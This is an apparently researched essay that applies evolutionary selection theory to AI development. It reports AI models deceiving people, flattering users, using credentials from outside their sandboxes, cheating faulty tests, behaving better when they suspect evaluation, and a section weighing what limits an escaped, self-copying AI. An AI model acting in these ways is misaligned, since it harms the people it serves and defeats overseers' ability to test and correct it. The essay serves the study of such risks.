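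Simulated shoppers never receive the product, so they can't return a watch case that isn't made of the advertised material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise invented claims and punish them. The results also depended on how they simulated the audience. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age and income, the models still became more persuasive, and populism and misleading sales pitches still increased. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

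El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test shows that the simulation predicted first impressions, not that people would keep buying from a seller that misled them. If AI agents start shopping for people, as El and Zou suggest they may, a simulated audience will model the real one much better.

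The experiment also leaves out the trap it is named after, in which an honest company loses its customers and must choose between lying and closing. Each model competed with its own earlier version. The experiment therefore tests how an audience's choices affect a model, which is the first half of Hendrycks's argument, but not whether competitors would have to behave the same way.

### Selection by thumbs-up

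In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar experiment on real users. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

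A small change of this sort can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 makes the flattering answer score higher, and every later training step pushes the model towards flattery.

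The update also passed a second round of selection. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

Darwin's distinction between methodical and unconscious selection applies here. OpenAI was selecting methodically against sycophancy, which its written standard for its models explicitly discouraged. The users who pressed thumbs-up were selecting unconsciously. They didn't intend to make the model flatter people, just as the owner of the pointers didn't intend to change the breed. For a few days their selection outweighed OpenAI's. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone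 feels about an answer on reading it and, like an egg count from a single cage, leaves out what happens afterwards.

Experiments suggest that the users' reaction wasn't a fluke. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Selection for flattery requires this kind of preference. The finding also weakens Cowen's argument that people will keep AI benign by favouring the AIs that please them, because some of what pleases people is bad for them or for those they have quarrelled with.

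But OpenAI corrected its mistake within days. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials went well. It acted quickly partly because the flattery was blatant. A milder version that users enjoyed and nobody complained about would be much harder to catch. Airline passengers had a strong interest in safety and knew when a plane had crashed, but people may never find out that a chatbot was wrong to encourage them.

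### Selection for safety

Developers also select against dangerous traits, sometimes to their own disadvantage. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

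According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable product in the middle of a race, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always wins. This is the kind of culling Boudry and Friederich mean when they compare developers to dog breeders. It also supports a worry of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, because the model that was better at working alone was also worse at staying within its instructions. One model can't establish that the two traits go together, but in this case the developer had to choose between autonomy and obedience.

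An unwanted behaviour became much rarer between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic has since tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

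OpenAI removed a variant, which the Price equation counts as selection. But shelving a model doesn't improve the next one unless developers also change how they make it. Anthropic instead released a successor that behaved differently from its predecessor, and most of that difference probably belongs to the equation's transmission term, as with the retrained agents in the earlier example. Developers can change a trait much faster this way than breeders can by choosing parents, which took many generations to make Belyaev's foxes tame.

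### Good conduct, or good conduct under test

The improvement from 39% to 3.1% may not reflect how Mythos 5.2 behaves in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in AISI's own tests, a pre-release version considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to Phoenix Technology's (2026) Chinese-language report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Unlike Belyaev's foxes, a model that detects signs of a test can pass either because it is disposed to stay within its limits or because it is disposed to do so only when somebody could be checking. Both kinds get the same score, so developers who select on scores alone will favour them equally. A model disposed mainly to please its grader, as o3 to some extent seemed to be, would pass for the second reason without any plan to deceive.

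Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test. The misbehaviour that testers observe is then

observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour they observe must come from the remaining cases. This sets an upper limit on how badly it behaves when it suspects nothing. For an observed rate of 3.1%, the limits are:

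| Share of cases in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is only an illustration, because it combines Anthropic's sandbox score with a figure from a different test by AISI. A model can also consider that something may be a test without believing it. The true rate could still be 3.1% in every row. But the more often a model suspects a test, the weaker its score is as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

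Models may suspect they are being tested more often than they say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has therefore also looked for signs of suspicion inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that these internal signs appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

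Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better or worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers added it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's hacking exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. The model seems to have used this suspicion as an excuse to behave badly. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

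Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in that exercise. The two explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The most direct way to settle such disagreements could be to repeat Hobbhahn's sort of experiment on the new model. Researchers would suppress Mythos 5.2's internal representation of being in a test, then run the sandbox scenarios again. If it still left the sandbox about 3% of the time, its restraint would not depend on thinking it was being tested. If the rate jumped towards 39%, much of the improvement would have come from the model behaving better because it thought it was being tested. Such interventions can disturb other parts of a model's reasoning, so a small rise would be hard to interpret. They also require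 access to a model's internals, which Apollo Research argues outside evaluators should have.

Testers can also make the test harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models suspected a test much less often there than in the standard setup. This lowers s in the arithmetic above, so a good score is stronger evidence. The advantage may fade if developers retrain their models on each new test until they pass it. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from such training may not carry over, so an unfamiliar test is more informative than a familiar one.

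The remaining evidence comes from actual use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for releasing models in stages and monitoring them as they work, instead of relying mainly on pre-release tests. A developer could then compare how often a model oversteps its limits in tests and in similar real tasks. Similar rates would be strong evidence of good conduct, but any failures in those tasks would have real consequences.

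Until such comparisons exist, bad results are more informative than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. By that standard, Mythos 5's 39% was a real warning. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is encouraging, but we can't yet tell from it how far the model's restraint extends beyond tests.

### The promise to pause

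Safety tests restrain a company only if it acts on the results. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cite this decision in a November 2026 statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the statement.

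The decision is some evidence for Hendrycks's view that rivalry weakens restraint. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, so one would expect it to be among the last to give in. It also gave up specifically the promise to stop alone, which would have meant losing ground to competitors. If it had stopped worrying about the risks, it would have had no reason to distinguish between pausing alone and pausing with others.

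But this was one company's choice, and nothing was eliminated. Anthropic resembles the government that looks at the table and decides to arm. It may also have doubted that a pause by one developer would make anyone safer. That doubt depends on rivalry too, but a company could have it without fearing for its own profits. A company that drops its promise to pause may still pause when a pause is due.

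OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra seven months later, although its rivals were still releasing models. The two decisions are compatible, because a short delay harms a company much less than an open-ended pause. Suppose a company loses 5% of its remaining customers for each month it falls behind. It would lose about 10% of its customers in a two-month delay and about 71% in a two-year pause. OpenAI's delay was short, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Competition this strong would let companies reject a faulty model and try again, but it would make them very reluctant to stop if the fault took years to fix.

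## What happens when programs copy themselves

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it decides which of its models get copied. Researchers have built populations of programs in which nobody makes that decision. They provide a computer, a set of rules and sometimes a first program, then let the programs copy themselves. These experiments are the most direct evidence of what blind selection does to software.

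### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best known of these worlds, Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of computer memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. An instruction is a single step, such as moving a number or jumping to another part of the program. Programs could read and run each other's code but not overwrite it, and they took turns using the processor. Once the soup was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest, though it deleted programs sooner if they made errors. The system also flipped about one bit, a single 0 or 1, for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied.

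Ray wrote the first program by hand. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It searched for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length from them, reserved that much memory and ran its copying routine. About 375 of these programs filled the soup.

Parasites arose when a single flipped bit changed 1100, the pattern marking the start of the copying routine, into 1110, the pattern marking the end of the program. The altered program therefore measured itself only as far as its copying routine and got a length of 45 instructions. Its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone, but when they searched for the missing routine, they ran a neighbour's if one was within reach. They also had only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80, which gave them an advantage over their hosts.

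Other types then evolved in response.

| Type | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant program | 79 | Copied itself, while the 45-instruction parasites around it died out |
| New parasite | 51 | Exploited the resistant programs |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and used parasites' processor time to make more copies |

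The hyper-parasite differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never handed back control, so the parasite's processor went on copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups. Cheats then invaded the groups. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the shortest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Much longer programs also appeared, including one of over 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out.

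Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing, although Ray had expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. This account comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories about such experiments.

But Ray had carefully designed the conditions for this evolution. He supplied the self-copier, the mutations and the deaths. He also designed a new programming language, because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks it. In his language, programs found pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. This made mutations less destructive. It also let a program find code belonging to its neighbour, which made parasites possible, though Ray didn't write them himself. He could choose whether selection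 favoured short or long programs by changing how the system shared out processor time. Tierra's runs eventually stopped producing anything new, so its programs didn't keep getting more complex.

### The programs that played dead

Charles Ofria, one of the creators of a similar system called Avida, wanted to study how programs become robust to harmful mutations. Programs in Avida copy themselves faster if they also perform certain calculations, and gains in copying speed would have confused the results. He therefore set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

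Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, in effect "playing dead", but in the main population they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

A program could pass the test without knowing it was in one. The system deleted any program that a mutation had made faster everywhere, but it kept those that were faster in the main population and stopped when they received the test's inputs. Their descendants inherited both traits. Such programs may have been very rare at first, but they were the only fast ones the system kept.

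Ofria then varied the test's inputs to match those in the main population. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because programs evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

Slipping through the test benefits a mutant's line because the test happens only once, while the advantage recurs every generation. Suppose the calculations let a program leave twice as many copies, so a program that performs them half the time leaves 1.5 times as many on average. Of 100 such mutants, 50 survive the test. Relative to ordinary programs, their line then grows to 75 after one generation, about 113 after two and 169 after three. Ofria finally solved the problem by following each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

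Boudry says deception is truly Darwinian only if it is heritable and useful, and deceivers outcompete honest agents over many generations. Ofria's programs are a clear case, even though a person controlled the conditions and was deliberately selecting against the trait that spread. Natural selection continued against that person's will, as it did with the breeders of Darwin's domestic animals. But Ofria's programs were a large, fast-breeding population. An AI company that tests a few candidate models a year gives selection far fewer candidates and generations to act on, so if its models behave differently in tests, the cause is more likely to be their training than a process like Ofria's.

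### Self-copiers from random code

Ray and Ofria both started with a hand-written program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with no such program, only a soup of 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long. They treated the strings as programs in a simple language with ten instructions, so most of the random bytes did nothing. In each round, the system picked pairs of strings, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated the two strings again. Nothing in the set-up rewarded copying.

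Self-copiers nevertheless took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only three runs, so they had rarely been there from the start. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

The researchers had built in two instructions that copied a single byte, and a way for each program to write on its neighbour. The loop that used these to copy a whole program emerged on its own. But no self-copiers appeared in another language, SUBLEQ, even after billions of steps. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in a more convenient variant. Self-copiers in the other languages were much shorter when they first appeared. Length matters because each extra byte that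 must have one particular value makes a self-copier 256 times less likely to arise by chance.

Some of the same researchers have since revised part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that could recognise a self-copier before it took over. On average, the interacting soup went through about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Completely random strings took about 29 million, but when half the bytes were working instructions, the average fell to 450,000. So interaction isn't an especially good way to find self-copiers, though they still needed it to spread.

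A self-copier can appear and still fail to spread. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers also planted a working self-copier in a fresh soup, and self-copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Other programs could overwrite the first copy before it multiplied.

### Whether cooperation evolved too

Cheating, parasitism and deception appear in such worlds, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stress, but so does cooperation. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran random programs on a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, some of the self-copying programs that emerged formed symbiotic communities while others competed for space. More capable self-copiers, or groups of them, then replaced the earlier ones, sometimes several times in a run.

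According to Ray, some programs in Tierra reproduced in groups because their neighbours were close relatives. This is what Hamilton's rule predicts, and it supports Hendrycks's expectation that AIs would cooperate more readily with their own copies than with humans.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with small robots that shows how much the outcome can depend on the set-up. The robots, which had blue lights, evolved to find food and avoid poison. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, they evolved to light up when they reached food, which helped others find it. When the robots had to compete, some lit up beside the poison instead. Others lit up at the food but drove behind it, where their rivals couldn't see the light.

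Cooperation can also outlast the conditions that favoured it. In a system called Aevol, digital organisms evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbours. The researchers then raised the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the experiment. In those populations, the cooperative genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. An AI's consideration for people might likewise be hard for competition to remove if it depended on the same abilities that made the AI useful, whereas a separate filter that blocks harmful requests would be easy to lose.

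### Evolution as a tool

Engineers use the same process to get things they want. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer code through what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls a loop that mimics natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A person writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
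2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and puts them into prompts for a language model.
3. The model writes altered versions.
4. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
5. The best versions that work correctly go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, for instance by evolving programs on separate "islands", so that one early success doesn't crowd out other programs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. AI models spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, so evolved code can help run AI itself. The method is also available outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

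Users decide what counts as fitness in AlphaEvolve, but they can find it hard to say what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

GenProg, an older system that evolves repairs for faulty software, shows that careless scoring can reward programs that don't work. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs had to match answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and its rivals full marks. When the researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.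 In each case people noticed, changed the scoring or banned the trick, and eventually got working repairs.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI agents. The system began with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own performance, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on coding tasks and kept it if it could still edit code. Even weak agents stayed in the archive and could become parents, since a poor design can lead to a good one later.

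After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, up from 14.2%. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of reviewing work. The system did worse without an archive, or when the original agent made all the changes.

Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and the agents couldn't change the rule for selecting parents or retrain the language model inside them, because retraining would have cost too much. Later systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides evolution by the productivity of whole clades, each made up of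 an ancestor and all its descendants. People still start these systems and choose the tasks, but they do less of the work after that.

### Inheritance without reproduction

Outside such loops, AI agents clearly meet two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and differences in fitness. Heredity is less certain. AI models have copied themselves in tests, but evolution also requires changes to persist from one agent to the next.

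Agents that work together may pass on changes in behaviour through the records they share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to a test, for instance by returning whatever answer the faulty test expected.

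In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, usually with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These are results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

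The model's parameters were the same throughout. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, by differing amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Whether this is selection depends on which population one counts. If the population is the agents, cheating agents left no more offspring than honest ones, because the experimenter decided how many agents to start. The whole rise in cheating then falls under the transmission term of the Price equation. If the population is the solutions in the record, these reproduced in a loose sense, and there was selection because accepted cheating solutions led to more of their own kind than honest ones did.

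This inheritance was strong while the record lasted but weak afterwards. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents still in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Changing agents reduced the gap from 38 percentage points to 7. If each further change shrank the gap by the same proportion, the next would leave little more than one point.

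Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after Vaid planted a single cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheating also began without a planted cheat. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, mainly because a sentence in their instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

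The timing of warnings also mattered. When honest agents posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of their teammates cheated. When the cheat was already accepted in the shared record, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. This would address the source of the problem, since a shared record can preserve a bad habit long after the agent that started it is gone.

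### Who controls reproduction

AI systems are also doing more to build their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's growing role raises the question of whether its makers still control its reproduction.

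That depends on which parts of a breeder's job Claude has taken over.

| System | Source of variation | What decides which variants stay | Who can stop the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Random errors | Competition for memory and processor time | The experimenter |
| AlphaEvolve | A language model | An evaluator that the user supplies | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents that edit their own code | Benchmarks that researchers chose | The researchers |
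| Claude | Anthropic's staff and, increasingly, Claude | Anthropic's tests and decisions, then customers | Anthropic |

In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes all the new variants, and the user still decides what counts as success. Claude could likewise lead far more than 26% of Anthropic's research while remaining domesticated. A single percentage doesn't separate work on better training methods from work on the tests that decide whether a model is fit for release. The tests matter more for control, because a model that designs them or grades the results influences which models get copied.

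Handing over some of the judging isn't necessarily reckless. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents it was checking. But it was looking for a kind of cheating that people already understood. GenProg's empty list passed tests that people had written, and the researchers caught it because they could see for themselves that the program didn't sort anything. As AI takes over more of the research, Anthropic's staff may lose that ability. They could then have no good basis for overruling Claude's recommendations, even if they kept the final say over every release.

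### What still limits a feral lineage

An AI that escaped and copied itself would not necessarily start an evolving lineage. The obstacles are a shortage of heritable variation, the size of the model, the cost of computing and the risk of detection.

The shortage of variation is probably the easiest to overcome. Random copying errors are unlikely to be enough, but an agent can change itself deliberately. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled their scores by rewriting the code around an unchanged model. This suggests that a lineage could evolve without training a new model. But those agents had a benchmark that showed which changes helped. Feral agents would have to devise their own tests or wait to see which copies survived, and waiting would be much slower.

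Size is a bigger obstacle, mainly because it restricts where a copy can run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, which is slow for a computer virus but not prohibitive. Finding a machine with enough fast memory to run it is harder. A smaller model would fit on many more machines but would be less capable. An agent could also leave the model where it was and send requests to a company's servers, but the company could cut it off.

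Cost limits growth even when suitable machines are available. Suppose a feral agent needs $1,000 of computing a month and brings in $1,500 by working or stealing. Two agents can then pay for a third each month, so their number grows by half. If each agent's income drops to $900, it can't keep itself running. Domesticated AI would push that income down, because customers could buy the same work from a legal supplier. Cheaper computing would reduce a feral agent's costs, but it would also let those suppliers lower their prices. Agents that stole their computing power would escape this competition but run a greater risk of being discovered.

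Detection is the hardest obstacle to judge. The owners of large data centres can see who is using and paying for their machines, which makes a large model much more conspicuous than a virus on a home computer. But they would have to look, and some might not object as long as they were paid. Ofria could stop his programs from evading him only because he could follow every line of descent, and nobody can do that across the internet. Ray saw the danger in 1991. He kept Tierra's programs inside a simulated computer, where they were only data to the real machine, chiefly because programs that evolved outside it might be hard to eradicate. Developers can test AI agents in the same kind of enclosure, but much of what customers want agents to do requires letting them out.

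## Whether selection can be steered or stopped for good

Locking a program in an enclosure interrupts selection because its descendants can't spread. The Price equation shows what any other method would have to achieve. If descendants take after their parents to a fixed degree, then in one round selection changes a population's average trait by

Δz̄ = h² × b × V/w̄

V is the variance of the trait, which measures how much members of the population differ. b is the number of extra copies a member leaves for each extra unit of the trait, and h² is the share of a parent's difference from the average that its descendants inherit. As before, w̄ is average fitness.

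In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 agents bent the rules, so V was 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Each agent that bent the rules gained an average of 0.1 extra copies, and h² was 1 because the copies were exact. Multiplying the three values gives 0.016, and dividing that by 1.02 gives the same rise of about 1.6 percentage points.

Since the formula multiplies these factors, selection on a trait stops if any of them is zero.

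| Factor at zero | What would be true of the agents | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| V | They all treat rules alike | A single world authority, or one approved design |
| h² | New agents don't take after the successful ones | People approve every copy, wipe memories and keep lineage records |
| b | Bending rules wins no extra orders | Taxes, fines and bans |

A remedy can target one trait and leave others alone. For example, a government could make rule-bending unprofitable and still let companies compete on accuracy, so progress needn't stop.

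But none of the factors stays at zero by itself. Suppose all agents keep the rules until retraining accidentally turns one in a million into a rule-bender with the usual 10% advantage. Rule-benders will equal rule-keepers in number after 145 cycles. That is much longer than the 15 cycles it took when a fifth of the agents bent the rules, but someone still has to find the rule-benders in that time.

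When Vaid replaced agents with fresh ones, most of the effect of having seen a cheat accepted disappeared. But customers want agents that remember their work, which makes inheritance hard to abolish. Lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose don't prevent inheritance, though they help people find a bad line of agents and withdraw it, while fines only work on conduct that somebody detects.

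A country that enforces any of these measures alone may also lose business to one that doesn't. The debate over stopping selection for good is therefore mostly about whether anyone could enforce such measures on everybody indefinitely, and whether we should want them to.

### What competition could take away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for global control in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers, where their owners can copy and edit them, and describes two scenarios in which the economy could keep growing. In one, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do each job better, until no conscious person is left. In the other, they stay conscious but only work, because those that spend time on anything else fall behind. Humour and art may have evolved partly as displays of quality,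 like a peacock's tail, and competition would no longer support them if there were easier ways to prove quality.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent serious competition. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful machine. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but argues that a good one would solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. A singleton could tax the ways of life that spread too easily and subsidise those worth keeping, without making everyone alike. This would change b but not V.

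Bostrom's scenarios are speculative, but competition has already transformed human life in ways that few people would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers ate worse than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but they got more food from the same land, so they had greater numbers when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't bad by definition, and many people today would rather have farming than not.

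Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi gives two reasons why they may not always be able to. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually bring them back down if there is a limit to the wealth people can extract from a given stock of resources. Second, technology changes too fast for selection to produce the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but selection could catch up if technology stopped changing.

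AI could remove another source of slack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced workers and soldiers, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content, as in some states that depend on oil revenue. Companies could also use their wealth to shape laws in ways that further weaken people's influence. This could happen even if no AI deceived anyone or sought power.

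Serving people has so far helped institutions survive, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the equation's b for this trait will fall to zero or below. Stopping selection is therefore not always good, because some of it benefits us.

People could lose their jobs to AI without losing control. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between the labour that gets something done, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. Parents who hire a guard for their children supply the values and let someone else do the work. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but human values might still compete if AIs work on our behalf. That depends on whether people can keep their property and votes once employers and governments no longer need their work.

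### Whether foresight ends blind selection

Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to fade, citing a long trend. For billions of years it was the only source of complex adaptations, but humans have since taken over part of that role. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, which Boudry and Friederich take as a sign of how far evolution has come under human control. They argue that if intelligence has already displaced so much blind selection, AIs that far surpassed us should displace more. They ask why such AIs would submit to a bumbling process when they could redesign themselves.

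The 96% overstates the trend, because more than a third of that mass is people, and nobody plans which of them will have children. Also, even if every member of a population plans, the population as a whole may not follow a plan. The polluting farmers on Alexander's lake each correctly foresaw that a filter would cost more than it saved. Superintelligent AIs could likewise each design themselves carefully to keep up with the others, and together produce a result that none of them wanted.

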